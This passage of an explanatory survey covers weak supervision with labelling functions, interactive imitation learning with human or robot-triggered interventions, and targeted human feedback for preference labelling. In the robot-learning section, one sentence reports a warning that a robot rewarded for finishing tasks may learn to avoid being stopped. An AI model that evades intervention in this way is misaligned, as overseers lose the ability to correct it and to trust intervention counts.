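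This is a fair result for the functions in one respect, since the comparison gave hand labelling the whole day, including the hours participants spent learning. But the participants did not label anything themselves, so the study compares experts writing rules with crowd workers labelling. The system's developers also taught the course, and an F1 of 30 is too low for most uses. Several people's rules covered more than one person's did, and when the researchers pooled all 125 functions from the workshop and modelled the dependencies among them, the label model alone scored 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions.

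With more time and larger training sets, Snorkel came close to full hand labelling:

| Task | Functions | Measure | Snorkel | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 18 | AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about weather | 102 | Accuracy | 65.6 | 68.8 |

AUC, given here as a percentage, is the chance that the classifier ranks an abnormal X-ray above a normal one. The labelling functions in that task used the radiologists' written reports, while the classifier used only the images. In the last task, each "function" was one crowd worker's votes, so that task tests the label model rather than written rules.

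*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's use of the method on a much larger scale. In one project, a developer wrote ten functions to detect a topic in 684,000 items, and the resulting classifier matched one trained on about 80,000 hand labels. In a second, eight functions for recognising a category of products were applied to 6.5 million items, and the classifier matched one trained on about 12,000 hand labels. Larger sets of hand labels produced better classifiers than the functions did, by 4.6 points of F1 with 175,000 labels in the topic project and by 5.1 points with 50,000 in the product project.

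These functions also drew on earlier work, including Google's topic model and its database of facts. To help them write and tune the system, the developers had collected hand-labelled development sets of 11,000 items for the topic project and 14,000 for the product project. When the researchers removed every function that depended on resources like Google's and kept only simple pattern rules, the system did worse than a classifier trained directly on those hand labels. Its F1 fell to 86% of the classifier's in the topic project and 63% in the product project. One developer did write only ten functions, but that count leaves out most of the human work behind the result.

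Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) extend this objection to the whole field in *Weaker Than You Think*. Methods that train on rule-made labels usually need some correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without any correct labels, the methods they tested barely improved on the rules' own labels. With more than about ten correctly labelled examples per category, training directly on those examples worked better on most of the eight datasets. Writing rules also requires someone who knows both the subject and programming, so labelling a few hundred examples by hand may be faster and cheaper.

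Zhang and colleagues reply that those datasets were too easy. On four of six older datasets, they found that rules stopped helping before the classifier had 200 correct labels, much as Zhu and colleagues had found. But rules still helped at 1,000 labels when the classifier had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories or Amazon reviews into 31. With 200 correct labels from a dataset of unfair contract terms, a classifier reached an F1 of 0.35, which rose to 0.58 when it also used rules written by a law student.

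The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 categories is about 13 per category, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues reported. Rules seem to save the most labour when there are many categories or when the important cases are rare, because an annotator labelling randomly chosen examples then has to read many to find enough of each kind. The 1,000 also excludes the labelled examples that rule writers study beforehand, which numbered 250 for the Amazon reviews.

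### What a rule leaves out

Experts can only write rules for clues they can describe. In a project with the US Food and Drug Administration to find chemical reactions in scientific papers, Snorkel's 16 rules had a precision of 79% but found only 22% of the reactions. The trained classifier found 39%, so it learned a good deal beyond the rules but still missed most of the reactions.

Labelling rules can also fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. The contacts function in the spam example works well until someone hacks a friend's account. A person reading a message from the stolen account might notice that the friend has never written in such a tone or asked for money, but the function votes "not spam" on every message from it.

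The classifier can learn these repeated errors. Zhu and colleagues found that models with extensive earlier training on general text at first predicted the true labels better than the rules did, but gradually picked up the rules' mistakes as training continued. Models with little earlier training copied the mistakes almost from the start. Additional training on correct human labels helped, largely because of the labels that contradicted a rule, and it helped much less when over 70% of the labels agreed with the rules.

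A mistaken idea of the task is harder to detect, as it is when annotators share a faulty guideline. If the author of the spam functions wrongly believes that newsletters users signed up for are spam, functions that look for discounts, shop addresses and unsubscribe links will agree with one another, and the label model will rate them as accurate. To find the mistake, the author needs labels from people who know what the users want. Snorkel assumes that such labels exist for development and testing. In the married-couples task, the development and test sets together had about 5,500 labels, about 50% more than the total number of X-rays in the radiology task.

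### Changing the rules

Rules make it easier to relabel data when intent changes. During its product project, Google widened the category to include accessories and parts. This made every old negative label unreliable, and even reusing the old positive labels slightly lowered F1. With hand labelling, the team would have had to check or discard the old data. Instead, one developer wrote the eight functions to fit the new definition, and the system relabelled everything.

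Engineers can also read a rule, test it and trace an error back to it. In a third Google project, which combined 140 sources to detect events in real time, the label model's accuracy estimates revealed poor sources that nobody had known about, and the engineers repaired or removed them. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, Zhang and colleagues improved an existing set of rules for finding relations between chemicals and proteins by changing keywords and accounting for the distance between the two names. Precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63, so more than a third of the labels were still wrong, and the share of examples that received a label fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Measured by F1, the new rules were as useful as about 1,600 correct labels, compared with 800 for the old ones.

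Somebody has to notice that a rule needs changing, and interactive systems try to make this easier. In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), the machine proposes labelling functions and an expert judges which ones are useful, instead of judging individual examples. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) describes Nemo, which chooses examples for people to look at while they think of new rules.

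*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Hsu, Karamanolakis and Gravano, 2024) describes a system that asks an expert about both rules and single examples. With ten answers, the system reached higher F1 scores than existing active-learning methods did with 100. One answer about a rule can label many examples, though judging a rule may take longer than labelling one example. The researchers also found that a rule's precision mattered more than how many examples it covered, which is a reason to let labelling functions abstain often. In these systems, unlike in the original Snorkel, the software determines when to consult the expert.

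### Language models as rules and rule writers

*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) uses prompts to a language model as labelling functions. An expert writes several questions, the language model answers them for each example, and an ordinary label model combines the answers. This removes much of the need for programming and lets experts use distinctions that they can explain but not easily reduce to keywords, such as whether an email tries to frighten the reader into paying. Constitutional AI takes a similar approach by giving a model general principles in ordinary language.

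Language models can also write the labelling functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025; workshop version 2023) prompts a model to write them as code. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), the model derives keyword rules from correctly labelled sentences. This reverses the original division of labour, because people label examples and the machine writes the rules. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) combines model-written rules with functions based on the text's statistics and meaning.

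The label model is also used to check data. *SALUS* (2026) looks for wrong reference answers in benchmarks that ask a system to turn a question into a database query. Its functions vote on evidence such as the result of running the query and how well the query fits the question, and the label model estimates the probability that the reference answer is correct. Expert review of every answer would be too expensive, the same reason Ratner and colleagues gave for data programming in 2016.

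It is less clear whether hand-written rules are still worth the effort when a language model can label examples directly. Zhang and colleagues made their measurements in 2025, but with hand-written rules and small classifiers of a type that dates from about 2019. In an earlier comparison, rules did worse, at least on an easy task. Zhu and colleagues cite a prompted language model that sorted news articles by topic with 85.9% accuracy after seeing four labelled examples. A leading method for learning from rules reached 84.2% with the rules and 20 labelled examples.

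Using several prompts as labelling functions also brings back the problem of correlated votes. If an expert gives one model five versions of the same question and it mislabels a message on the first, it will probably mislabel that message on the others. A label model that assumes independence would then count one mistake as five pieces of evidence.

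## Robot learning: deciding when a person steps in

A self-driving car's mistakes determine which situations it has to handle next. If it steers too far left, it sees a different stretch of road a moment later, whereas a spam filter that mislabels one email still receives the same next email. People can't label the car's situations in advance because nobody knows what they will be. Researchers therefore collect some of the training data while the robot is running, and they need a consultation trigger, a mechanism for deciding when a person steps in.

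A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions. In imitation learning, the policy learns from examples that pair a situation, such as a camera image, with the action an expert took. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy on recorded demonstrations, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on written responses.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 situations of the kind the expert met. One mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covered, where the policy may go on making mistakes until the task ends. In this worst case, the policy spends an average of about 5 steps of a 100-step task in error, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. In a 200-step task the average is about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

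Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, then:

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T² · ε

Some tasks are as bad as this bound allows. In more forgiving ones, the policy can recover from a mistake, but it has to learn how, and skilled experts rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations show few recoveries. In one experiment, the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. and always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy trained on its play often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations did not cover, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not help.

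### DAgger: an expert labels every situation

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the expert.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation it reaches.
3. The researchers add these labels to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
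4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some randomly chosen steps. This keeps a weak policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds and data, at least one of the policies satisfies a better bound:

expected cost ≤ expected cost of the expert + u · T · ε + a constant

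Here ε is the error of the best single policy across the situations the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert can't recover, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the guarantee depends on such assumptions and doesn't ensure good performance from limited data.

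Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. The person labelled each image with the correct joystick position, giving about 1,000 labels per lap. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. By then the person had labelled about 15,000 images, or about 50 minutes of driving at five images per second. Many of these images showed stretches that the policy already drove well.

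### HG-DAgger: a watching person takes over

Besides taking a lot of work, labelling every situation can distort the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. In DAgger's simplest form, the policy drives while the person turns a wheel that does nothing. If control switches randomly between them, the car seems to respond late, and the person may start to overcorrect. The labels then differ from how the person would normally drive, even though the person knows what to do.

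In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. Only the actions from these recoveries go into the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger against behavioural cloning and DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. All three started from a policy trained on 10,000 human labels. Each then received five rounds of about 2,000 more labels, although HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because the policy rarely got into danger. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the person controlled fewer steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse.

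Kelly and colleagues also used a real car with simulated obstacles. In the first 5,000 recorded samples, the car collided once and left the road six times with behavioural cloning, did each once with DAgger, and did neither with HG-DAgger. They caution that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

The label counts also leave out most of the human work. The expert had to watch whenever the policy was driving, and on the real car a second person sat ready as a safety driver. Kelly and colleagues don't report how often the expert stepped in, how long the watching took or how tiring it was. They note that the method is unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

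Human takeovers can also help automate the decision about when a person steps in. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks as one policy and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' actions disagreed. They recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in situations below the threshold as when it started above it. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but a robot could also use one to decide when to call for help.

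### ThriftyDAgger: the robot calls for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that calls a person when its situation looks novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much five networks, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, disagree. It measures risk with another network, which estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state. A familiar situation can still be risky, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg and the robot is likely to fail.

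The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help, such as at 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that the same share of the situations the robot has already visited would exceed it. Once called, the person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its median. This makes interventions longer but less frequent.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Every method started with 30 human demonstrations. The interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps, while behavioural cloning got 15 more demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods that call in a person when they predict that the robot's action will differ too much from the person's.

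| Method | What triggers help | Interventions | Human actions after the first 30 demonstrations | Later successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | None | 1,317 | 24 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Watching person | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 |

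Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as interventions that a knowledgeable person chooses. But ThriftyDAgger received 2.4 times as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so its higher success rate could partly come from having more data. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a version without the novelty test used 2,555 human actions and succeeded only 49 times.

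Results on the other tasks were mixed. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger in 56, and ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions (4,196 against 2,858). On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, with similar amounts of human control. Behavioural cloning never completed the cable task.

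The watching person did have one clear advantage in preventing failures during training. Across the three tasks, only one of 228 training attempts failed under HG-DAgger, compared with 21 of 227 under ThriftyDAgger. Dropping a ring in a simulation is harmless, but the same difference in failure rates would matter a great deal for a car.

### The cost of watching and switching

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as:

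burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times the person takes control, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of human actions per intervention. The unit for both L and I is the length of one action. In the ring task, HG-DAgger's burden is 124 × L + 1,705, and ThriftyDAgger's is 84 × L + 4,153. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if the time lost in switching, L, is more than about 61 actions.

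However, the formula leaves out the effort of watching. HG-DAgger's supervisor also had to watch the 8,295 steps that the robot controlled. If watching a step takes about 30% as much effort as performing one, the two methods require equal effort even if switching takes none.

A study with ten participants measured some of these burdens directly. Each participant supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the methods that call for help, participants played a card-matching game until a chime sounded, then went to help the robot. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game.

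| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Seconds of attention to the robots | Completed tasks | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 793 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger required only about 10% more human actions than ThriftyDAgger, but more than twice as much attention. Some of the difference in attention arose because the software took longer to show three robots at once, but HG-DAgger would have needed about 70% more attention even if its sessions had been as short as ThriftyDAgger's. These figures are for three robots, and someone watching only one might find it easier to keep up.

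Participants reported more mental effort and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. SafeDAgger interrupted them most often, and they felt it kept doing so in very similar situations. The card scores are weaker evidence that switching itself slowed participants down. They found about 6.4 pairs per free minute with SafeDAgger and 6.5 with LazyDAgger, which interrupted them less than half as often. They found 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger, so most of their higher score with it came from having more free time.

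How researchers count expert effort can also change which method looks better. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) gave each method 2,000 steps of expert involvement in a driving simulator. For HG-DAgger they counted every step the expert watched, and for ThriftyDAgger only the steps the expert controlled. HG-DAgger's policy then completed 61% of test drives and ThriftyDAgger's 58%, but HG-DAgger had learned from only about 900 expert actions and ThriftyDAgger from about 2,000. For the same number of expert actions, HG-DAgger may well have been the better method in that simulator.

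### Inattentive people and confident robots

A person who decides when to correct a robot may step in too late or not at all. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this with a threshold for how large an error must be before the person reacts. A focused expert has a low threshold and takes over promptly, while a distracted one has a high threshold and responds only to critical errors or misses them entirely. A missed error puts the robot at risk and leaves the dataset without a correction that the policy needed.

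Even attentive people don't always improve on what the robot was about to do. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people familiar with remote control supervise simulated robots on three tasks, over roughly 2,000 attempts. They tended to step in when progress stalled. The study compared each human correction with the robot's own proposed action, using an estimate of how well the task would go after each. The human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The estimate came from a fully trained reference policy, so it may undervalue human approaches that differ from that policy's. Still, treating every correction as right would teach the robot many actions that were no better than its own.

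Some newer interfaces try to make late corrections more useful, though they still need someone to pay attention. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that lets the operator return the robot to any point in the previous five seconds, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) instead lets the operator preview the robot's planned movement and correct it beforehand.

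When the robot decides when to ask for help, it may fail to ask because it is wrong without being uncertain. Networks trained on the same demonstrations can all choose the same wrong action, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Near-copies of a labelling function cause the same problem in Snorkel. In Cai and colleagues' driving simulator, a car ahead suddenly turned right, and the human supervisor saw that the policy needed help, but the disagreement among its networks stayed below the threshold for requesting it. Later, the disagreement crossed the threshold on a curve that the supervisor thought the policy could handle.

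The paper's own method, AIM, is designed to learn when an expert would step in. The expert first watches two runs and makes corrections. AIM then trains a network to give high values to robot actions that differ from the expert's and low values to the expert's own actions. It requests help when the value is in the top 5%. With the same budget of 2,000 steps, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. In a second task, navigating four rooms, AIM reached the goal 63% of the time, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 20% for HG-DAgger.

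These results suggest that the quality of the trigger matters more than whether a person or a machine provides it. But the "experts" in the experiments were trained neural networks, which don't get distracted or need time to understand a situation before stepping in. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with people.

The trigger can also use evidence from outside the policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model that watches the robot's camera images and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot calls for help if progress drops sharply, as when it loses its grip on an object, or if progress stops for too long. This can catch a policy that is confidently repeating a failed grasp. On four simulated tasks, the trigger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 at its best settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed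 attempts in which the robot called for help and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't.

In the simulated tasks, the expert was another policy, but Li and colleagues also tested the method with a human operator on four physical tasks. They report that it did better than the other automatic triggers in most cases. The trigger settings were the same for the physical and simulated tasks, so users may not need to tune them for each task. The progress model can also make mistakes, but these affect only the timing of the person's interventions, and the policy still learns from human actions.

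### Human and automatic triggers in recent work

An accurate alarm can still produce poor training data. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who takes over too early spends effort on actions the robot could already perform, while a late takeover misses part of what the robot needs to learn. The method checks the person's first actions after each takeover. If the person immediately reverses the robot's movement, the method lowers its threshold for calling a person so that the next call comes sooner. If the robot would have done the same as the person, the method raises the threshold.

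In tests on 11 simulated tasks, TimelyDAgger's policies succeeded more often than the alternatives in most settings. Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of expert actions, so their comparison is a better test of when a person should step in than Hoque and colleagues' ring task.

Despite these advances, several projects from 2026 still have a person watch the robot. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses a procedure based on HG-DAgger to train a robot to fold clothes. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches every training attempt and steps in when, for example, the robot is about to drop a phone. If the robot fails, the person recreates the failed situation and demonstrates how to recover. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding human corrections raised success rates by an average of 25% over training on recorded data alone. This result supports the original case for interactive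 learning, but it doesn't compare interventions triggered by a person with those triggered automatically.

One likely reason to keep a person there is that somebody has to reset the objects and protect the equipment anyway. An automatic trigger therefore saves little attention when there is only one robot. It should save more when one person supervises several, as in Hoque and colleagues' study, provided the robots don't all need help at once.

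Counting interventions becomes less informative as more of the process is automated. In ALOE, people stepped in often at first and less as the policy improved. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that total human work can rise even as takeovers fall, because people may spend more time on demonstrations, checking results or maintaining the automatic trigger. A robot rewarded for finishing its task may also learn to avoid being stopped, so fewer interventions don't always mean that it needs less help. The survey recommends that researchers report each kind of human work separately and state what triggers an intervention, who can respond and how quickly.

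## Targeted feedback: people label only the doubtful comparisons

To reduce the human work of labelling preference pairs, a language model can label all the pairs while people correct only the labels that are probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) that this worked as well as full human annotation when people labelled only 6% to 7% of the pairs. They intended the method for companies that want a model adapted to their own preferences but have few experts who are allowed to see the data.

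### How RLTHF finds the doubtful pairs

An LLM first labels every pair, using a written description of the task and of what makes a response good. A reward model then trains on those labels. It can't fit them all equally well, so it mainly learns the patterns that most of them share, such as a preference for replies that answer the question. For each pair, RLTHF then calculates a margin:

margin = r(response the LLM preferred) − r(other response)

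A large positive margin means that the reward model scores the LLM's preferred response much higher than the other. A margin near zero means that it scores the two about equally. A large negative margin means that the LLM's label conflicts with patterns in the other labels.

RLTHF sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest, which gives a falling curve, and looks for two sharp bends in it. Labels before the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly correct. Beyond the lower bend, the "knee", many more are wrong. A third position, the "reflection point", is where the margin is as far below zero as the elbow's margin is above it. If the elbow is at +3 and the knee at +0.5, the reflection point is at −3, and RLTHF treats the pairs like this:

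| Position on the curve | Example margin | What happens to the LLM's label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the elbow | +5 | The next reward model trains on it |
| Between the elbow and the knee | +2 | The next reward model trains on it only if it is far enough from the knee |
| Between the knee and the reflection point | −1 | A person checks it, if the round's budget allows |
| Beyond the reflection point | −4 | RLTHF reverses it without asking anyone |

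People start labeling at the reflection point and skip the middle of the curve. Xu and colleagues expect the LLM's labels in the middle to be right slightly more than half the time, so most human labels there would only confirm them. Human labels beyond the knee are more likely to change the LLM's labels.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and the safer LLM labels, and two settings control the mixture. The back-off ratio determines how far from the knee an LLM label must be to be included. A high ratio keeps out more errors but leaves out more kinds of pairs, so it starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the training data, normally four. Without this repetition, the far more numerous LLM labels would outweigh the human corrections. The new reward model ranks all the pairs again, including those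 left out of its training, and people label another batch.

In each round, people label 4% of the pairs in a randomly chosen quarter of the dataset. That is 1% of the whole dataset, so six rounds use 6% and seven use 7%. After the last round, the reward model labels the entire dataset, and a language model is trained on those labels with DPO.

The method depends on the LLM's mistakes looking unusual. If the LLM nearly always prefers the longer of two replies, the reward model will learn to reward length, and the mistaken labels will get high margins, so people will not normally see them. When the LLM correctly prefers a short reply, its label will contradict the pattern, and RLTHF may reverse it. To catch a large mismatch, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. They found none in their experiments.

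### What the targeted labels achieved

Xu and colleagues used two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs of assistant replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR has about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the first labels.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o picked the right response in 74.7% of test pairs. RLTHF's reward model did so in 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. Per human label, RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as labelling randomly chosen pairs did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This is partly because, if GPT-4o is right on three pairs in four, three of every four random human labels only confirm its choice.

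The researchers then trained language models with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model that training started from. The figures are the percentage of these comparisons each trained model won.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
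| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

On HH-RLHF, training on GPT-4o's labels alone did not improve the model. RLTHF slightly outperformed full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy labels. But with 4,000 test prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points from chance, and the judge was a language model.

The researchers removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. In these tests, a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, produced the first labels, and the reward models started at 75.0% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 74.7% on TL;DR.

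| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels, without back-off or amplification | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Without human labels, five rounds of cleaning and retraining achieved almost nothing, so the method needs people. But the targeted human labels also achieved almost nothing until the researchers kept doubtful LLM labels out of the training data and repeated the human ones. This weakens the comparison with random selection, because the random baseline only mixed its human labels into GPT-4o's. A fairer test would apply the same two steps to the random baseline. Without it, one can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs and how much from those steps.

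### What counted as a human label

The "human" labels in these experiments came from existing datasets rather than new annotation. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all the experiments, including the comparison with full human labelling.

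By this standard, the original annotators were right on only 75% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 80% of the TL;DR pairs. GPT-4o was about as accurate, at 74.7% and 78.8%, although its figures are for test pairs and theirs are for training pairs. Consistent with this, DPO models trained on the original human labels won 51.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, close to the 49.2% and 59.2% for models trained on GPT-4o's labels. The gap that RLTHF closes is therefore mostly between GPT-4o's labels and the corrected labels, and the original annotators' labels were about as far from the corrected ones.

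The alteration also makes the task easier. The altered labels all match one reward model's scores, so another reward model should be able to learn them. Real annotators don't follow a single scoring function. Some of the original labels that were reversed were surely mistakes, but others may have recorded a minority's real preference, like many of the disagreements that *Diverging Preferences* examined.

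Xu and colleagues defend the step by noting that earlier work had found many wrong labels in both datasets and had corrected them in a similar way. They argue that such errors come from heavy workloads, so annotators with only 6% of the pairs to label would make fewer of them. They also point out that DPO improved by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR with the altered labels.

The HH-RLHF result is decent evidence that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, at least in the opinion of an LLM judge. The argument about workload is plausible but untested. Doubtful pairs are also harder for people, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong human labels were mixed in with the very pairs that RLTHF selects. Replacing an LLM's labels with a person's changes their accuracy by a simple amount:

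gain per label = w − e

Here w and e are the error rates of the LLM and the person on the chosen pairs. Suppose the LLM is wrong on 25% of random pairs and 60% of targeted ones. If people make no errors, targeting raises the gain per label from 0.25 to 0.60. If people are wrong on 10% of random pairs and 35% of targeted ones, the gain rises only from 0.15 to 0.25. If the targeted pairs are so close that people are wrong on half of them, targeting gains only 0.10 per label, less than the 0.15 from random selection.

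The experiments therefore support only the claim that labels for about 6% of the pairs would be enough to recover most of a single standard, if annotators applied it consistently and a reward model could learn it. How close RLTHF would come to matching full human annotation with ordinary annotators is still unknown.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

Letting a model choose the comparisons is an old idea in preference learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people which of two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, was better. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, then drew many pairs of clips and asked people about those on which the models' predictions varied most. ThriftyDAgger later used the same kind of disagreement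 between models to recognise unfamiliar situations.

People took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for each robot task took under an hour, and people judged less than 1% of the behaviour in training. Much of the saving in human work came from the reward model, which scored all the behaviour that people never saw. Choosing which comparisons to show people contributed less. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation and reported that it made the results worse on some tasks.

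A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated these mixed results and found that the benefit depended on properties that varied with the environment and the task. The amount of earlier data also matters. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), after 50 initial random questions, a simulated running robot scored 41.6 when further questions were selected by the models' disagreement and 34.2 when they were selected at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial questions, probably because the models had too little data for their disagreement to mean much. It was also smaller with 100, probably because they had already learned most of what they needed.

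Choosing uncertain comparisons can also matter less than what each comparison shows. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Under a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour in each clip made a bigger difference.

### Random pairs are hard to beat

Language models have already learned a lot before preference training begins, so clever selection may have less to add. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* using online DPO, in which the model repeatedly generates new responses and trains on fresh labels for them. They selected the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain and, for each prompt, the pair of responses whose scores differed most. They calculated the scores from the model's own probabilities using the DPO formula. The baseline chose pairs at random.

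The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters, and prompts that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing pairs and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness prompts, selection preserved more of the models' general ability, but random pairs gave higher win rates.

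Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points under one judge and 12 under another. Results varied widely between runs because some collapsed. With selected pairs, the average barely changed. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may prevent occasional collapses but is hard to recommend as a default. They tested only one selection method, so their results may not apply to others.

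Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 models of very different sizes wrote responses. A group of reward models estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection method used these estimates to choose two responses for labelling. The researchers compared selection methods by training the same model on each method's pairs and measuring its average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a separate reward model on the pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2.

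| Selection method | What it looks for | Average gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that might be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One probably good and one probably bad response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest gap in quality that seems plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
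| DeltaQwen | One response each from a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

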